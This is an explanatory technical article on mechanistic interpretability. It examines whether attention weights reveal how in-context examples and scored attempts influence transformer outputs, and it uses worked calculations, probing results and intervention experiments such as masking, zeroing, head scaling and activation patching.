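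Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network in which each vector depended on only one word. The average agreement between attention and gradients was much higher in that network, at 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect attention agreed less well in the BiLSTM because each of its vectors can contain information from every word in the text. Vectors in the later layers of a transformer have the same property.

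### Attention to one example can retrieve another

Earlier layers copy content between tokens, so attention to a token in a later layer can also retrieve content that came from other tokens. This affects comparisons of whole examples when content has been copied between examples, because attention to one example may then retrieve information from another. Copying within an example, such as when a label token gathers content from the review before it, does not affect these comparisons.

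Attention rollout tries to correct for this by combining the attention weights of successive layers. In each layer, it averages the weights over heads and gives half the total weight to the position's own vector, because the residual stream carries that vector forward. It then multiplies the layers' matrices to estimate how much of the final vector came from each original token.

Suppose a prompt contains examples A and B, each reduced to one token, followed by the position that produces the answer. In the first layer, B gives a weight of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to itself, while the answer position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer position gives 0.2 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.3 to itself. After the correction for the residual stream, B's vector is 0.3 from A and 0.7 from B, and the answer position's second-layer weights are 0.10 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.65 for itself.

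| Example | Attention weight in the second layer | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.175 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 |

B receives two and a half times as much attention as A in the second layer, but rollout attributes the same share to both. Rollout is still only a rough estimate because it treats all value vectors as equally long, ignores their direction and leaves out the feedforward blocks. Gradient times input avoids these particular simplifications because it follows the actual computation.

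Each example's vectors can take in content only from earlier examples, so the last example's vectors may contain content from all the others. In Kaneko and Baldwin's prompts, the last attempt has the highest score. Attention to it in a late layer might therefore retrieve a comparison of all eight attempts, or even content from a worse one. A researcher can test this by masking attention between the attempts, so that their vectors don't share content, and checking whether the correlation remains.

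### Three effects of adding examples

Even a perfect measure of what a head retrieves from the examples would miss part of the examples' effect. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) divides the change in a head's output from adding examples to the prompt into three parts.

Take one head at one position in the test question or answer. Without examples, its weighted sum of value vectors is z₀, and all its attention goes to the question and answer tokens. With examples in the prompt, they receive a total share λ of the attention, and the other tokens receive 1 − λ. Let r be the weighted average of the examples' value vectors, using weights that add up to 1 within the examples. Let z₁ be the same kind of average over the other tokens. The new output is:

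z = λr + (1 − λ)z₁

Subtracting z₀ and splitting it into λz₀ and (1 − λ)z₀ gives:

z − z₀ = λr − λz₀ + (1 − λ)(z₁ − z₀)

The first term is the content the head retrieves from the examples. The second is the content it loses because some of its attention goes to the examples instead of the other tokens. The third comes from changes to the vectors of the question and answer tokens, since earlier layers may have added information from the examples to them. Those changes can alter both these tokens' value vectors and how the head divides its attention among the tokens.

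Suppose λ = 0.3, z₀ = (1, 0), r = (0, 2) and z₁ = (1.5, 0.5).

| Part of the change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content retrieved from the examples | 0.3 × (0, 2) | (0, 0.60) |
| Attention taken from other tokens | −0.3 × (1, 0) | (−0.30, 0) |
| Changes to the other tokens | 0.7 × (0.5, 0.5) | (0.35, 0.35) |
| Total | | (0.05, 0.95) |

The second and third terms almost cancel in the first entry, and the third term accounts for more than a third of the change in the second entry. Attention mass on the examples is λ, the coefficient of the first two terms. It does not fully measure either term, and it does not indicate the size of z₁ − z₀.

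If example i has attention mass m_i and its value vectors have the weighted average r_i, the first two terms of the formula add up to Σ_i m_i(r_i − z₀). An example therefore has a direct effect through this head only to the extent that r_i differs from z₀, which the head would have written anyway. If the two are equal, the direct effect is zero however much attention the example receives.

The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for every softmax head but does not determine which part is largest. Researchers can measure the parts by running the model with and without the examples and recording λ, r, z₀ and z₁. In the first layer, the third term is zero if the model encodes only the distances between tokens, because no earlier layer has changed the question's representation. The term can grow in later layers, so attention to the examples in those layers may understate their total effect.

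Woo and colleagues then tested whether they could reproduce the effect of examples without keeping the examples in the prompt. They compared attention outputs with and without a fixed set of examples and fitted a correction to each layer's output matrix. On 12 classification tasks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 73.5 per cent with no examples, 78.6 per cent with examples in the prompt and 80.7 per cent with the correction alone. A version that added the same vector for every input averaged 72.8 per cent, which suggests that the useful correction depends on the input.

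With the correction, the model cannot attend to the examples because they are no longer in the prompt. Much of their benefit may therefore come from changing how the model processes the question, which does not require repeatedly retrieving information from the examples. The comparison isn't exact, however, because the researchers fitted the correction using 25 additional labelled cases per class, which may have contributed to the gain.

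### Does low attention mean that a model ignores its examples?

Neither high nor low attention to an example proves how much the example affects the output. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) concluded, partly from heat maps showing low attention, that strong models largely ignore examples of math questions with worked solutions. The paper also based this conclusion on accuracy measurements, and the two kinds of evidence should be assessed separately.

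The accuracy results are the stronger evidence. The researchers first corrected a scoring script that took the last number in an answer, even when the model had put its final answer in a box earlier in the text. After the correction, models such as the Qwen2.5 series generally did at least as well without examples as with them. Older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still benefited from examples.

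They then damaged the worked solutions by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words or replacing every word. In most settings, this had little effect on the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. These tests change the examples and measure the result without relying on attention weights, so they are good evidence that the solutions did not improve accuracy in these models.

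The heat maps add much less evidence. The main ones show a single head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B for one randomly selected problem, and the appendix shows averages over heads for every layer. Cheng and colleagues saw low attention from generated tokens to the examples and higher attention to the question and instructions. But they compared colours for individual tokens, and the examples contain many more tokens than the question.

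Suppose the examples have 1,000 tokens with a weight of 0.0005 each, and the question has 50 tokens with a weight of 0.005 each. The examples receive a total weight of 0.50 and the question receives 0.25. The heat maps convert each weight a to a colour value of about 1 + ln(a)/15, with a minimum of 0. This gives 0.49 for each example token and 0.65 for each question token, so the examples look less important even though they receive twice as much attention in total.

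Even if the totals were low, the examples could still affect the output. If λ is 0.02 at the generated tokens, the third term in Woo and colleagues' decomposition still has a coefficient of 0.98, and that term includes any information that passed from the examples to the question tokens in earlier layers. To rule this out, a study would need to measure attention to the examples from every later position, including the question, in every layer, and check that the value vectors were not long enough to make up for small weights.

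Cheng and colleagues' own results show that the examples changed the models' answers. On 1,319 problems from GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 problems wrong in both conditions.

| Result on a problem | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Wrong in both conditions | 91 |
| Wrong only without examples | 92 |
| Wrong only with examples | 91 |

Adding the examples changed whether the answer was right on 183 problems, or 14 per cent of the test. Accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The model always selected the most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the changed answers. Irrelevant text might also have changed some of them, so these changes don't show that the model learned anything from the solutions.

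The examples had a clearer effect on format. Under the original scoring script, they raised accuracy because they led the models to write answers in a form the script could parse. This benefit shrank as the researchers removed more of the examples' content, though even the phrase "So the answer is" preserved some of it. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as format alignment, meaning the models used the examples to format their answers but not to reason better.

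## Interpreting a correlation that peaks in late layers

Kaneko and Baldwin found the strongest correlation between attention and score in a late layer of every model. They relate this to earlier work in which later layers handled higher-level semantics. On this view, a model has to process a score through many layers before its attention can vary with the score. But late layers might also attend to the best attempt because they are retrieving content for the answer, or because earlier layers have already produced an answer that resembles that attempt. Some layer in each model must also have the highest correlation, so part of the peak may come from selecting that layer.

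### Where the peaks are

Layer 25 is most of the way through a 32-layer model but less than a third of the way through an 80-layer one, so the table also gives each layer as a percentage of the model's depth. Score-following heads are those whose dot product q·k at the score token had a correlation above 0.6 with the score.

| Model | Best layer for attention | Main layers of score-following heads | Best layer for decoding the score |
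|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 25 of 32 (78%) | 24–28 (75–88%) | 26 (81%) |
| Llama-3 70B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 62–72 (78–90%) | 70 (88%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 22 of 32 (69%) | 21–26 (66–81%) | 24 (75%) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 52 of 64 (81%) | 48–56 (75–88%) | 54 (84%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 27–32 (75–89%) | 30 (83%) |

Selecting the highest layer inflates its correlation, but that alone would not put the peak in the same region every time. If every layer were equally likely to come out highest and the five results were independent, the probability of all five peaks falling in the last third would be about 0.4 per cent. The results are not independent, because the models have similar architectures and received the same kind of prompt, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for where the peaks are.

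Selection can, however, make a broad rise look like a narrow peak. Kaneko and Baldwin report only the average and the highest correlation for each model, but these two figures limit what the full curve can look like. If the average is a mean over layers, the layers of Llama-3 8B average 0.31 and none exceeds 0.54, so at least 57 per cent of them must have a positive correlation. For the other models, the minimum is 60 to 63 per cent. If the correlation averaged 0.50 in the last third of Llama-3 8B and 0.30 in the middle third, the first third would still have to average 0.13. (These limits do not apply if they averaged the attention weights over layers before calculating the correlation.)

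The full curve would also provide a control. In the first layer, the score cannot affect attention to the text of an attempt, even through the query, because the token that produces the query has not yet received information from other tokens. If a study measures attention to the text alone and finds a correlation in the first layer, something other than the score must cause it, such as position, length or wording. The same cause may also contribute to the correlations in later layers.

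The number of heads is less clear than their location. Kaneko and Baldwin found between 7 and 31 score-following heads per model, or 3.5 to 4.9 per cent of the heads they counted. Their totals work out to eight heads per layer in four of the models, but four per layer in Qwen3 4B (144 heads in 36 layers). *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) singles out a head numbered 29 in one layer of Qwen3 4B, so that layer must have at least 29 heads. The model's published configuration has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads per layer, not four of either. In Llama-3 8B, 12 score-following heads would be 4.7 per cent of 256 key-value heads but 1.2 per cent of 1,024 query heads.

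Correlations above the 0.6 threshold can also arise by chance, but this is much less likely if Kaneko and Baldwin averaged over many prompts, as they probably did. With eight attempts in a single prompt, about 6 per cent of heads would exceed 0.6 even if no head responded to the score, which is more than the share they found. The highest correlation among 256 such heads would be about 0.9, not the 0.72 they report for Llama-3 8B, and those above 0.6 would be scattered over all layers.

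### Decoding the score from the residual stream

Kaneko and Baldwin trained linear probes to find out where a model represents the score. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Here, the vector is the residual stream at the score token. They fitted one probe per layer on 80 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest. R² is the share of the variance in the scores that the predictions account for.

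| Model | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

They conclude that early layers do not yet represent the score explicitly, which is surprising because the score is printed in the prompt. Before the first layer, the vector at the token "78" is the model's embedding of "78", which is the same wherever the token occurs. Whole-number scores from 0 to 100 produce at most 101 different embeddings, and in Llama-3 8B each has 4,096 entries. Because there are so many more entries than embeddings, some linear probe almost certainly assigns every embedding exactly the right number. If the test scores also occurred in the probe's training examples,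 R² should be close to 1 before the first layer and remain high for some layers after it, because the residual stream carries the embedding forward.

Other studies have decoded numbers from early layers, including numbers absent from the probe's training data. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) examined models that have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, and recovered the integers from the embeddings with very high accuracy. Its probe used wave-like patterns in the embeddings, which an ordinary linear probe might miss. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) used linear probes on LLaMA-2-7B. After the first layer, the probes' predictions mostly reflected how many digits a number had, but by layer 10 of 32 they were nearly perfect. Layer 10 is in the first third of the model, and Kaneko and Baldwin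 report an average R² of 0.12 for that third of Llama-3 8B.

Two complications in how models encode numbers are too small to explain the gap. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) presents evidence that models compress numbers roughly logarithmically, so that 10 and 20 are further apart than 80 and 90. A linear probe fits such a scale imperfectly, but if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a linear function of the logarithm still accounts for 75 per cent of their variance. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes predicted the logarithm with an R² above 0.998 in one layer of Mistral-7B, although the paper attributes this close fit to the very specific prompt formats.

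Models may also store the digits of a number separately, which complicates the interpretation further. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) decoded each digit with its own probe and found especially low accuracy only before the first three layers had combined information from the context. The same probes partly worked on number words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, where accuracy peaked at 68.6 per cent at layer 14. Even for words, the best layer was 44 per cent of the way through the model, compared with 81 per cent for the scores.

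The low early values may have a technical cause. A tokenizer that splits "78" into "7" and "8" could lower them, because the vector at "8" contains nothing about the first digit until an attention head copies it there. This seems an unlikely explanation, since Qwen3's tokenizer splits numbers into digits and Llama 3's keeps up to three digits together, yet the two models have almost the same R² in early layers. Kaneko and Baldwin may instead have probed a token next to the number, or penalised large weights in the probe, a common precaution against overfitting. Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer, so the same penalty would lower R² most in early layers unless they rescaled the vectors first.

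Part of the late R² may also come from position. The attempts appear in ascending order of score, so a probe that can distinguish the second attempt from the seventh can partly predict the score without decoding the number. If half of the variance in scores lies within prompts and position accounts for 90 per cent of that half, position alone would give an R² of 0.45.

A researcher can test for these problems by fitting the probe to the embeddings, where it should succeed, and by using prompts in random order. They can also apply a probe fitted on one layer to all the others, as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) does for numbers in general. If a probe fitted on a late layer also works on early layers, the representation was already present in those layers.

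If the score is available by about layer 10, attention could in principle track it soon afterwards. The model would not need a separate step to compare the scores, because the softmax compares them when it divides each exponential by the total. The order of the peaks does not support a late representation either. In every model, the best layer for decoding comes one or two layers after the best layer for attention, and a head can only use what earlier layers have produced. The gap is too small to prove anything, but it does not suggest that the score had to become decodable before attention could track it.

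### Setting the score tokens to zero

Kaneko and Baldwin also tested the layers by intervention. They set the hidden representations at the score tokens to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correlation between score and log-probability change remained. Zeroing reduced the correlation little in early layers, most near the best layer for attention, and slightly less in the final layers. They conclude that late layers causally process the score.

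The result in early layers is hard to reconcile with the description. Zeroing the whole residual stream at a score token after the first layer removes the number from all later layers, apart from anything another token has already copied. This is nearly the same as leaving the scores out of the prompt, which gave a correlation of only 0.06 on DROP. Zeroing should therefore do the most damage in early layers and less in later ones, because by then other tokens have had more layers in which to copy the score.

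The description does not settle what exactly they set to zero. The following predictions are inferences from how a transformer works, not results.

| What is zero at the score tokens | Damage in an early layer | Damage near the best layer for attention | Damage in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole residual stream after the layer | Very large | Smaller, if other tokens have copied the score | None |
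| Only what the layer adds to the stream | Small, unless later heads need what it adds | Depends on what later heads need | None |
| Only the keys and values in the layer | Small, if few heads there use the score | Largest, if most heads that use the score are there | Small |
| Reported result | Minimal | Largest | Slightly less than the largest |

The first two entries in the last column are "None" because no attention follows the last layer, so changing the stream at a score token can no longer affect what the model writes next.

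The reported pattern fits best if Kaneko and Baldwin removed the keys and values in one layer and left the residual stream intact for the next. The experiment would then measure how much the output depends on attention to the score tokens in each layer. That would be good evidence that late heads use the scores, but not that the scores become available only in late layers. The first-layer result would settle which version they ran, because zeroing the whole stream before that layer should bring the correlation down to the level of the prompts without scores.

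Zeroing a score's vector can also draw attention away from other tokens. In these models, a vector of zeros produces a key of zeros, so its dot product with any query is 0. If the scaled dot products of two other tokens are −2 and −3, the zeroed token receives 84 per cent of the attention and contributes nothing, like an attention sink. Some of the damage near the peak could therefore come from late heads losing access to the text of the attempts. Replacing the score's vector with one from another score would avoid this.

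### Where examples affect the answer

Experiments with question-answer pairs can help interpret the late peak, although they measure different things. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four text-classification tasks with one example per class. They proposed that each example's label word, such as "Positive", collects information from the example's text in early layers, and that later layers retrieve this information to make the prediction.

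To test the role of the early layers, the researchers stopped the label words from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed many predictions, while doing it in the last five had almost no effect. For the later layers, they tested how well the final token's attention to each label word identified the label the model went on to predict. The AUC was close to 0.8 in deep layers. This means that if we compare a case in which the model predicted a given label with one in which it did not, attention to that label word is higher in the first case about 80 per cent of the time.

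An AUC of 0.8 cannot be compared with a Spearman correlation, and "deep" here covers the whole second half of the model, starting at layer 25 of GPT2-XL's 48. More importantly, Wang and colleagues related attention to the model's own prediction rather than to the quality of the example. Even when a model wrongly predicts "Positive", the "Positive" example will still tend to receive more attention. If better examples also resemble the model's answer, attention could correlate with quality for the same reason.

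*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in seven newer models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. The paper examines two properties of the vectors at the end of the prompt: separability, which is whether a straight boundary separates the vectors of positive and negative reviews, and alignment, which is whether the separation points in the direction the model uses to choose between the two label words. Suppose positive reviews have the vector (1, 0) and negative ones (−1, 0), but the model chooses its label by the second entry. The reviews are perfectly separable, but the model can do no better than guess because the second entry is 0 for both.

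Separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment rose steeply in the middle and late layers. Examples in the prompt improved accuracy mainly by increasing alignment, and had little effect on separability. When Yang, Cho and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with uninformative ones, alignment worsened and accuracy fell as a result, although the two stages remained visible. This supports the view that late layers turn information the model already has into an answer, and that the quality of the examples affects how well they do this.

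Noise in the examples also leaves a trace much earlier. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, gave models small tasks such as converting a letter to upper case or naming the next letter, with the same test question for each letter task, so that only the examples identified the task. For two tasks with variances v₁ and v₂ and mean vectors m₁ and m₂ at the end of the prompt, they calculated:

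(v₁ + v₂) ÷ (2 × ‖m₁ − m₂‖²)

The ratio is low when prompts for the same task produce similar vectors and prompts for different tasks produce different ones. For example, within-task variances of 2 and 4 and a squared distance of 12 between tasks give a ratio of 0.25. In every model tested, the ratio fell through the early layers to a minimum at an intermediate layer, then rose. The vector from that intermediate layer also worked best for transferring the task to a prompt without examples. In later layers, the models increasingly combined the task with the test question to produce an answer.

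Jiang and colleagues then made some of the examples wrong. More wrong examples raised the ratio in all layers. Accuracy held up until about 40 per cent were wrong, which was also when prompts for the same task began to differ as much as prompts for different tasks. Whether the examples are correct therefore affects the model's representation of the task well before the layers where Kaneko and Baldwin find their peaks. One of the models, Mamba, has no attention and showed the same fall and rise, so the pattern does not depend on attention weights.

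None of these measures shows in which layers attention to the examples is necessary. Sia, Mueller and Duh tested this directly in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024) by putting five translation examples in the prompt and blocking all attention to them from a given layer onwards. If the model still translates well, attention to the examples isn't necessary from that layer onwards.

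| Model | Task | Layer after which attention to the examples adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English to French | about 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French to English | about 13 of 32 (41%) |
| BLOOM 3B | Translation | 15–20 of 30 (50–67%) |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Translation | about 25 of 32 (78%) |
| StarCoder2 7B | Writing code | 20–23 of 32 (63–72%) |

The attention correlation peaks at layer 25 in Llama-3 8B, which has the same number of layers as Llama 3.1 8B. Attention that late is almost unnecessary for translation. In the Llama models, performance rose from negligible to nearly optimal over only a few layers, so the point at which they had identified the task was fairly distinct.

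In an older experiment, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023, *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial*) changed the strength of attention instead of blocking it. They multiplied the keys of each example by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, which scales the dot products by the same factor. A factor of 1.1 therefore increases attention where the dot product is positive and decreases it where it is negative. They chose the factors by checking how well the model could predict the hidden label of each example from the others. With eight examples, the scaling raised the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT model on a sentiment task from 64.9 to 76.5 per cent.

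Changing the keys in only a few consecutive layers of this model made almost no difference when those layers were the first or last ones. Changing the keys in a few middle layers worked better than changing them in all layers. A correlation that peaks in late layers therefore does not imply that attention has its greatest effect there.

Both interventions used ordinary examples, which mainly serve to identify the task. Once a model has identified the task as translation into French, it can ignore the example sentences. Scored attempts may require attention in later layers, because a model trying to improve on the best of eight attempts may need to retrieve wording from that attempt while writing. The masking results are a reason to test late-layer attention in score-conditioned prompts, but they don't show that it is useless there.

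### Late layers and misleading examples

If late layers mainly produce the answer, they should also respond to bad examples that influence it. Jiao and colleagues tested this by giving four Qwen3 and Llama models examples of an unknown rule, such as an arithmetic operation, and making one example follow a different rule. The models could not do the tasks without examples. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. On the arithmetic task, when the wrong example changed Qwen3 4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the wrong rule 81 per cent of the time.

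Linear probes could detect both the correct and the wrong rule in early-to-middle layers. Jiao and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream in an earlier layer to see what the model would answer from there. The probability of either rule was close to zero until the late layers, where both rose together, so the models had represented the conflict long before they began to favour an answer. In the last layer shown, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and 0 when all examples were correct.

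They also looked for the heads responsible. In early and middle layers, they found heads that attended strongly to particular positions and whose output changed greatly when the example there was wrong. Across heads, these two properties were only weakly correlated, so a head's mean attention to an example was a poor guide to how much a wrong answer in it changed the head's output. In late layers, they found heads whose contribution shifted from the correct rule towards the wrong one. When they removed some of the early heads, the late heads shifted less, which suggests that the late response depends partly on the output of earlier heads.

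Removing five to ten heads of either kind usually improved accuracy on prompts with a wrong example, while removing random heads lowered it. The relative improvement exceeded 10 per cent only in Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the two larger models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, it was below 5 per cent, so the selected heads account for only a small part of the problem there.

Jiao and colleagues cite the 2023 study *Overthinking the Truth* as earlier evidence that some attention heads promote incorrect predictions when the examples are misleading. Late heads evidently respond to bad examples as well as good ones. In prompts with accurate scores, a head that promotes whichever attempt looks most relevant to the answer will usually promote the best one, so its attention will correlate with quality. In a prompt with a wrong but influential example, a similar head could attend most to the worst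 attempt. A study that includes only accurate scores cannot distinguish a head that responds to quality from one that responds to apparent relevance.

### Retrieval or a decision already made

The evidence from numbers and from conflicting rules makes it unlikely that attention peaks late because the model represents quality only in late layers. More plausibly, late layers attend to good attempts while producing the answer. This attention could supply content that changes the answer, or it could result from a preference that earlier layers formed, as it does in the GPT-2 Small head that suppresses copying. The correlation that Wang and colleagues found between attention and the predicted label is compatible with either explanation.

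If the zeroing experiment removed only keys and values, it favours retrieval, because damage near the peak would mean that late attention to the scores still affects the output. The experiment is weaker evidence about attention to the text of the attempts, which would supply the content for a new answer. If the model had already selected the best attempt by layer 20, attention to its text at layer 25 might add nothing.

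The logit lens can show when the preference appears. If the eight attempts begin with different words, a researcher can record the probability of the best attempt's first word in each layer, at the position before the first generated token. If this probability rises several layers before attention starts to follow the score, the attention probably reflects an earlier decision. If it rises only afterwards, retrieval is more likely. The logit lens can miss a preference that the model has not yet converted into the form its output step uses, so a late rise is weaker evidence than an early one.

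The masking method of Sia and colleagues would provide a causal test. In Llama-3 8B, the researcher would block attention from the generated tokens to all eight attempts from layer 17 onwards, then remeasure the correlation between score and log-probability change. If the correlation stayed near its original range of 0.52 to 0.61, the model would not need the attention at layer 25, however closely that attention follows the scores. If the correlation fell sharply, the researcher could start the mask one layer later each time to find where attention to the attempts stops mattering. That layer could be well before or after the one with the highest correlation.

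## Testing by intervention whether attention carries the effect

To test whether attention carries the score's effect on the output, a researcher has to change something and measure the output again. Changing the prompt tests whether the model uses what was changed. Blocking attention tests whether the model needs a particular route from the examples to the answer, and exchanging attention weights between two runs tests whether the effect passes through those weights.

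### Changing the prompt

The simplest way to test whether a model uses the scores it is shown is to change one of them. Nothing inside the model is held fixed, so the result includes every route by which the score can affect the output. But raising one attempt's score from 60 to 90 also raises the average and may push another attempt out of first place. Swapping the scores of two attempts keeps the set of scores the same, but it can still produce implausible pairs, such as a score of 95 beside an obvious failure, and a model may respond to these differently than to accurate scores.

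Removing an example tests whether the example as a whole matters, but it also moves later examples to earlier positions and redistributes the missing example's attention among the remaining tokens. Replacing the example with irrelevant text of the same length would keep the positions fixed, although that text could have effects of its own.

### Blocking attention to an example

A researcher can use an attention mask to block attention between chosen positions. The text stays the same, and so do the example's own vectors if no earlier intervention has changed them.

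*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes that blocking attention to one token redistributes it to the others. In the earlier case with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, blocking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.731 and 0.269. The output may then change because the head copies more from these tokens, not because it lost the first one. The problem is smaller when the blocked example had little weight. If it had 0.10, the other weights each rise by only 11 per cent. As a control, the study also blocked a comparable connection that should not matter.

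*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) likewise calls for controls that block other connections in the same layers, because blocking changes the model's computation rather than its input. For scored attempts, a good control would block attention to a different attempt that receives a similar attention mass.

A small effect from blocking attention to an example does not prove that the example was unimportant. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocked attention from the final position to the examples in windows of five layers and cautions that the effect depends on the window. The model may obtain the same information in another layer or through other tokens. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows this in a model that had to read a letter from an image. When the researchers stopped one group of tokens from attending to the image, 96.4 per cent of the answers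 survived, but only 2.6 per cent did when they also blocked 32 heads at the answer position.

In-context examples can also influence a model's answer indirectly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, gave models four labelled examples and distinguished the content words from punctuation, conjunctions and template words such as "Answer:". They then either blocked the test question's attention to the content words or deleted those words from the examples. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

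| Model | Intact prompt | Attention to content words blocked | Content words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 72.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 70.4 |

Blocking attention to the content words made little difference because the template words and punctuation already carried information from them. When Bai and colleagues blocked attention to the template words instead, the accuracy of Llama 33B fell by 32.7 points. Deleting words also makes the prompt less natural, which may explain part of the results in the last column. Even so, blocking only the text of a scored attempt may leave its content available at the label "score:" or at the number, so it is safer to block the whole attempt, including its labels.

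### Compensation by other heads

The compensation that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small also occurs in other models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer can cause another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the outputs of single heads in Pythia-1B with their outputs on other text. Later parts of the model compensated for many of the late-layer heads, but imperfectly, so a small effect remained.

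Patching can avoid some of this compensation, but its result depends on the direction of copying. A researcher can corrupt a head by copying its output from an altered run into an intact one, or restore it by copying its output from the intact run into the altered one. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, while restoring one brings back the whole answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one destroys the answer and restoring one has no effect.

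Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two results an interaction effect. They ranked all heads in GPT-2 small by each method on a task where the model has to name the right person. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.919 when the two prompts differed only by a swap of names, but 0.509 when they differed more. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15. They also prove an upper limit on the interaction effect. This limit shrinks as the two runs become more alike, which is a good reason to change only two scores in a long prompt.

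Adding up single-head effects doesn't solve the problem either. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the correct name's logit lead fell by 3.68. It fell further when they replaced only the 26 heads known to perform the task, so replacing the other 118 must have offset part of that drop.

### Scaling the score-following heads

Kaneko and Baldwin multiplied the output of their score-following heads by 1.5 or 0.5 and remeasured the correlation between score and log-probability change. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads that had a similar distribution across layers.

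| Model | Score-following heads × 1.5 | Score-following heads × 0.5 | Random heads × 1.5 | Random heads × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +18% | −35% | +2% | −3% |
| Llama-3 70B | +23% | −42% | +4% | −2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | +15% | −31% | +1% | −4% |
| Olmo 3 32B | +21% | −38% | +3% | −1% |
| Qwen3 4B | +16% | −33% | +2% | −3% |

If these are relative changes, the average correlation of 0.56 in Llama-3 8B would rise to about 0.66 or fall to about 0.37. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter, because a few per cent of the heads account for a substantial part of the correlation, and the correlation changes in the expected direction in every model.

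Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that the heads are responsible for score-weighted computation, but the experiment can't show that the heads matter because of their attention weights. Multiplying a head's output, Σ_j α_j f(x_j), by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying every vector f(x_j) it copies by 1.5. The head's own attention weights α_j stay the same, apart from any change caused by scaling heads in earlier layers.

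Suppose a head attends equally to all eight attempts but copies longer vectors from the high-scoring ones. Scaling its output would strengthen the effect of the score, as it would for a head that attends more to high scores. The selected heads do favour high scores in their dot products, but they may also copy different content from high and low scores. Scaling their output scales the effects of both the attention and the copied content, along with whatever the heads copy from the instruction and other tokens.

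Position could also explain the result. The last attempts have the highest scores, so amplifying a head that promotes them would also strengthen the correlation. The shuffled-score control is too ambiguous to rule this out.

The random heads are also a weak control because they match the selected heads only by layer. Many of them may attend mostly to a sink and have small outputs, in which case scaling them would hardly change anything. A stronger control would use heads that attend to the attempts as much as the selected heads do and have equally large outputs, but whose attention doesn't follow the score.

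Scaling can also produce internal states that the model rarely encounters. Halving the outputs changed the correlation about twice as much as raising them by half, although both change the outputs by the same amount. The correlation therefore doesn't change in proportion to the outputs, so we can't extrapolate from these figures to estimate how much correlation would remain without the heads.

### Exchanging attention weights or values

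A researcher can test the attention weights themselves by running the model on two prompts and inserting the weights from one run into the other, which keeps its own value vectors. Swapping the queries and keys together is equivalent, because they determine the weights. The opposite test swaps the value vectors and keeps the weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that freezing the weights separates effects that pass through them from effects that pass through the values.

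*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer that computes two-digit answers, replacing the keys and values of one input digit with those from another problem. This tests what information attention carries from that digit without removing the connection. Because the keys and values were patched together, it doesn't show whether any difference comes from the attention weights or from the content being passed.

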